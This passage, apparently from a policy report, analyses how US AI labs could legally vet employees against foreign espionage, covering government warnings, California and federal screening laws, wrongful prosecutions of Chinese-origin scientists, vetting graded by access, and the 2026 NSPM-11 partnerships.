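An agency with information about an employee may decide not to share it with the employer. If the company suddenly dismisses an engineer, the foreign intelligence service may work out that one of its officers has a leak or a compromised phone. The FBI may also prefer to keep watching so it can identify the handler and collect admissible evidence, while the employer wants the copying to stop. Those aims coincided at GE, where the FBI needed the company's help to lure Xu. The bureau has less reason to tell a company whose help it doesn't need.

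Even when officials warn a company, the warning may be hard to use. They may name a person without sharing the evidence, as seems to have happened at Twitter, and the company must then act on an accusation it can't test. If Alzabarah had opened a handful of accounts instead of thousands, Twitter's executives might have had only the officials' word. Kelley's case is a reason for some caution about relying on their word.

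The US government has changed its arrangements for this work several times. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from getting advanced technology. The strike force was meant to use intelligence and data to spot early threats to trade secrets, according to Bloomberg News' *US ‘Strike Force’ to Thwart Theft or Use of Disruptive Technology*. It brought together the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 federal prosecutors' offices, and its tasks included building partnerships with companies, according to STL.News' *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. Much of its work concerned export violations, and it reportedly no longer exists.

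In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its founding memorandum refers to protecting American leadership in AI against "misuse of SI by foreign state and state-sponsored actors". The task force is to organise enforcement, keep investigations from interfering with one another, recommend priorities, deal with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, coordinate civil lawsuits and draft guidance. The listed duties do not include warning a company about one of its employees, although a separate 2026 presidential memorandum covers government help to AI labs.

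## What an AI lab can lawfully find out, and what government help would add

An AI lab can lawfully learn a good deal about its staff, though it can't search intelligence files. It is hard to judge how much screening the leading labs now do, because they have published little about it and most of the detail comes from unnamed people talking to reporters.

### What the labs say and what reporters have heard

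According to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The company does not appear to have published what the vetting involves. Jacob Coxon's claim that Anthropic ran no background checks could still be true if the vetting covers only some jobs, began after Anthropic hired him, or consists only of references and an identity check.

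Anthropic's job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* describes an investigator who would interview employees, watch for outside threats to them and analyse logs from software that flags unusual behaviour or file transfers. Experience of counterintelligence investigations is a plus. Most of this work concerns current employees, and most known insiders turned after they were hired. In 2025 the company also announced "multiple clearance levels" and permissions tied to each role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. These internal levels are separate from government security clearances.

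Anthropic said in its IPO filing that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there, and warned that outsiders might press employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has pressed employees for data. The statement about false identities is better evidence because it describes something that has happened.

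OpenAI's statements are more general. Its spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states, according to The Indian Express, but her reported remarks don't mention checks on applicants. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with each company's plans, reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI is also advertising for a senior investigator with counterintelligence skills, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

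Most of what is publicly known about staff training also comes from unnamed people. In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, people familiar with OpenAI's sessions described a scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and starts asking about work. OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and warns them about agents who offer sex or romance. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. This training addresses recruitment that happens after hiring, which checks on applicants cannot catch. But it depends on employees reporting approaches, and most of the simulated approaches in MITRE's experiment went unreported.

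### Looking for foreign ties without the government

A lab could run a foreign-tie review with its own staff. The simplest step is a yearly form where employees declare outside work, foreign businesses and foreign funding. To catch someone who lies, as Linwei Ding probably would have, the lab has to compare the form with records the employee doesn't control.

Company registers are the most useful of these. China's national register names a company's legal representative and senior officers, and often its shareholders. Hong Kong and the United Kingdom also publish directors' names. A search can find an undeclared directorship, but it will miss a company held through a relative or one not yet registered.

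Patents list the inventors and usually the owner, while scientific papers list the authors' affiliations and often their funders. If these records show a second post at a foreign university that is missing from someone's CV, the lab has good reason to ask about it. But the records arrive late. Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, by which time an insider may have finished copying.

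Chinese universities and local governments used to publish the names of people who had won places on talent programmes. From about 2018, when American investigators were scrutinising them, many removed the lists, though some old copies survive. The lists included only winners, so Ding's application in December 2023 would not have appeared on one.

Some companies sell this kind of searching. Strider, an American company, collects public records in foreign languages and looks for links between organisations, people and foreign states. Its chief executive told the Financial Times that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. He may be right, but his company sells protection against such targeting. There appears to be no independent measure of how often Strider's matches are wrong, or of how many insiders its searches have caught.

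False matches are likely because many people share a name. Nearly 300,000 people in China are called Zhang Wei, written with the same two characters, and many different Chinese names become identical when written in the Latin alphabet. Suppose the lab from the earlier example searches a company register for its 1,900 employees from China, and one in ten matches a company officer by coincidence. That gives about 190 false matches. If five employees have undeclared companies and the search finds four of them, the lab has about 194 names to check, of which only 4 are correct matches.

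Asking employees how they write their names in Chinese would remove many false matches. The lab could then privately ask those who still match whether the company is theirs. This would be a small burden on innocent employees, but it would alert a guilty one to the lab's inquiry.

Even a correct match may be harmless. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, so many Chinese engineers have a relative who belongs to it. Others have a parent at a state university or own part of a relative's shop. A review that counts such ties without considering what the employee does for the relative or company will mostly pick out people who grew up in China.

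### Which checks the law lets a lab copy

An AI lab could not copy the nuclear programme in full, because the FBI searches its fingerprint files for private employers only where a statute allows it. Such statutes cover nuclear plants, banks and securities firms, but no comparable federal statute covers AI labs. A lab would normally buy a report from an agency that searches court records by name and date of birth, and these searches can also confuse two people.

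Federal law also bars most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests. Disability law prohibits them from requiring a psychological assessment like the one used for nuclear workers before making a job offer.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is the main federal law on purchased reports, and it covers criminal and employment history as well as credit. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate written document that it wants a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The act stops agencies from reporting most arrests and unpaid debts after seven years, but that limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, which would include nearly every engineer at a leading lab.

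California, where most of these labs have their headquarters, adds requirements through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security, explains that an employer ordering a report from an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent foreign-influence checks. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

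Lyons has a point about routine checks by outside firms, because a recruit who reads the report learns which ties the investigators found and can tell the foreign intelligence service. But the obstacle is narrower than his testimony suggests. ICRAA's requirements to notify the person and get consent in advance don't apply when an employer orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, and federal law has a similar exception.

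ICRAA also mainly covers reports that outside agencies sell. A lab's own investigators can search foreign company registers and patents without triggering most of it, although they must generally share any arrest or court records they collect. California's general privacy law lets applicants and employees ask a large company what personal information it holds on them. It is less clear how far that law's exceptions would let a lab withhold a counterintelligence file.

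The right to see a report protects people whom investigators have confused with someone else. If a lab wrongly links an applicant to a company in Shenzhen and never tells her, she can't point out that the company belongs to another woman with the same name.

California also limits the use of criminal records. Most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer, and they may not consider an arrest that led to no conviction. Before withdrawing an offer because of a conviction, they must consider the offence, how long ago it happened and the duties of the job, and let the applicant respond. Under federal law, a blanket ban on people with criminal records can be unlawful if it excludes some racial groups far more than others, though the Trump administration has told agencies to give such cases low priority. These limits would do little to hinder a lab in catching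 spies, because none of the technology insiders described above had a reported criminal record.

Credit reports are easier to use. California lets employers consult them only for certain jobs, but those include jobs with access to trade secrets, so a lab could lawfully run the credit check used in the nuclear industry on most of its engineers.

### Nationality and national origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people worse because of their national origin. A lab therefore can't limit a review of foreign ties to its Chinese-born staff. Title VII has a security exception that lets an employer refuse to employ someone who fails to meet a requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job for national security. A lab could not use this exception for a requirement it set itself.

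A separate immigration statute bans discrimination based on citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not engineers on temporary work visas. Employers may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

Mistakes about these exceptions can be expensive. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens, partly by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents.

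Export controls give labs a lawful reason to consider nationality. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his first known upload. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, became one five years before OpenAI hired him, and Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter was an American citizen. A review limited to foreign persons would have skipped all three at the relevant time.

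Nationality rules can be blunt. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all users and kept its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, but left the idea out of a June executive order because industry objected.

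The idea still has supporters outside government. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. They could, but so could their citizen colleagues, and the companies would need to know which people in either group to worry about.

### When suspicion falls on the wrong person

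Several American prosecutions of scientists of Chinese origin have collapsed. In 2014 the FBI arrested Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist. She had asked an official for information about dams, and the official reported her. Chen had visited family in China and met a former classmate who had become a senior official there. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2015, and in 2022 the government settled her claims for about $1.8 million.

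In 2015, prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sending China the design of a restricted laboratory device. They dropped the case after other physicists explained that his diagrams did not show that device. In January 2021, the FBI arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly hiding Chinese connections from the Energy Department when he applied for a grant. Prosecutors dropped that case a year later, after learning that the department had not required him to disclose those connections.

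A lab might avoid some of these errors. Its own engineers could probably have read Xi's diagrams correctly, and a clear written rule about what staff must disclose would have prevented most of the confusion about Gang Chen. Sherry Chen's case is harder, because it began with an ordinary trip home and a colleague's report, the kind of report the nuclear industry encourages. In a case like hers, the best a lab could do is make quiet inquiries and leave the person in their job in the meantime.

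These cases don't show how often investigators are wrong. Some suspicions about hidden ties are correct, as with Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist convicted in 2021 of lying about his part in China's Thousand Talents Program. Lieber is not of Chinese origin, so a screen by ancestry would have missed him. But the other cases collapsed even though the FBI and prosecutors had reviewed them and a grand jury or judge had approved the charges. A lab's investigator has fewer facts, and a candidate rejected on suspicion may never learn why.

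The labs also depend on the people most likely to come under suspicion. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China's talent programmes recruit such researchers, including some with no Chinese background. If a wrongful accusation drives one of them to move to China, they take everything they know with them without breaking any law.

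### Vetting graded by access

Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. The vetting would be part of a technology control plan, a written procedure that defence contractors and chip makers already use to control who may see restricted technology. For most staff, labs would check only immigration status and government restriction lists. They would review the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or switch off its safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. Labs would judge them by factors adapted from the government's clearance guidelines.

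The middle level comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology. Under that section, nationality alone doesn't bar a person from access. One route to approval is screening employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These are regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. The section was written for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so a US lab could copy its test but not use it as legal permission.

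The test is fairer than a nationality ban, but in practice it may come close to one for Chinese researchers. A loyal engineer who flies to Shanghai every year to see her parents counts as having regular travel to China and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The regulation presumes that someone with substantive contacts is a risk, but a lab would do better to treat the contacts as a reason for an interview.

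In the earlier example, 4 of the 500 staff with sensitive access are spies. If the test flags 3 of those spies and 200 of the 496 loyal people, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.9, and a flagged person has about a 1 in 68 chance of being a spy. But 203 people are few enough to investigate properly. At 20 hours each, the work would occupy a little over two investigators for a year. The same test on all 5,000 staff would flag about 2,000.

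This arithmetic depends on the lab knowing who has access to what. Former OpenAI staff and others told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, because most of the code sat in a single repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. If the critics are right about how much the shared code reveals, a large share of the engineers would need close vetting. Physical access matters too, since Alfozan is accused of bugging a room he was not authorized to use.

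Other industries log who opens stored files, but an AI model can produce restricted information on request, so Khawam and Schnabel want labs to log what employees ask internal models and what the models return. Such logs could help expose an insider whose vetting found nothing suspicious.

The SL5 Standard for AI Security, from the SL5 Task Force, also calls for graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to Khawam and Schnabel. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the think tank RAND defined for AI labs, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

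Some people would still be hard to place under either scheme. US policy under the ITAR is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel expect labs to keep Chinese researchers out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. This would exclude people by nationality, but only from a few projects.

### What the June 2026 memorandum offers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about the government's own use of AI. One subsection directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence and joint security testing.

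The agencies' 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. There appears to be no public account of an agency vetting a lab employee under the memorandum. This is weak evidence that none has, since the agencies and the labs would both have reasons to keep quiet.

The help is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes, so a lab can decline it. An agency can also refuse to give it, because the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

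The subsection on partnerships omits the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, although the memorandum is addressed to the bureau's director, among others. The agencies it does name have experience vetting people. The Department of War runs most security-clearance investigations, and the Director of National Intelligence oversees clearance policy. But they may know less than the FBI about which engineers in San Francisco have been meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

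The memorandum also leaves existing law in place. The Privacy Act restricts what agencies may disclose from their files about citizens and permanent residents, although an employee's written consent would remove much of this obstacle. It is doubtful that a voluntary partnership counts as a security programme under Title VII, so a lab that dismissed a Chinese-born engineer on an agency's recommendation alone might still have to defend itself in a discrimination suit.

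Other federal efforts have less to do with vetting. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has called state espionage a reality that AI companies must guard against. But the force's committees listed in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and none deals with personnel.

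A Senate bill introduced in September, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, and to recertify that information at least every 90 days. It has not become law, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. If it passed, the Pentagon would at least learn which checks a lab counts as strict vetting.

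### A yes or no, a warning or a clearance

Government help could take three main forms. The table sets them beside vetting that a lab does alone.

| Design | Who decides | What the employee may contest | Insiders it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab vets by access | The lab | Errors in purchased reports; discrimination, in court | People whose ties are in no form or public record |
| The government returns a yes or no | A government agency | The result, if the law provides a review, perhaps without seeing the evidence | Anyone no agency suspects, and anyone recruited after the last check |
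| The government shares a warning | An agency decides whether to warn; the lab decides what to do | The lab's action, but usually not the intelligence | Anyone no agency suspects, and suspects the agency keeps to itself |
| The government grants clearances | The government's adjudicators | The stated reasons, through an appeal inside the government; courts rarely review the merits | People who lie successfully, and those who turn later and leave no trace |

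The yes-or-no design would copy the FBI's screening of people who work with dangerous pathogens. It would answer Lyons's objection, because the counterintelligence file would stay with the government. Khawam and Schnabel favour a softer version in which labs receive recommendations about access. They also suggest Congress could override the relevant parts of ICRAA for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

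Neither the lab nor the employee can judge the evidence behind the government's answer. If a foreign service sends three graduates to apply and the government refuses one, the service learns which of them the Americans suspect. An agency that wanted to keep watching the suspect might therefore approve that applicant, and the lab would take the approval as reassurance.

Agencies can already warn labs about employees without new legislation, as Western officials warned Twitter. Warnings can help catch employees recruited after hiring, because an agency can send one at any time. But most private employees in the United States can lose their jobs without a stated reason, so someone named in a mistaken warning might be dismissed without learning that it existed. To limit this harm, a lab could first restrict the person's access and check its own logs, then dismiss them only if the logs supported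 the warning.

An agency that wants to warn a company about an insider also needs to reach the right person there. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned in November and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. The officials' belief doesn't prove that she was an asset or that Huang told her anything. But a security team that reports to the chief executive is badly placed to act on a warning about him, so the agency would need a contact on the board.

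Clearances are the most thorough option and protect the employee more than the other two, since someone refused a clearance normally receives written reasons and can appeal. They would suit a small team of citizens on a classified project. Requiring them across a whole lab would be very disruptive because almost all non-citizens would be excluded. If half of the 500 people with sensitive access were non-citizens, the lab would have to move up to 250 people to other work, including most of the loyal non-citizens.
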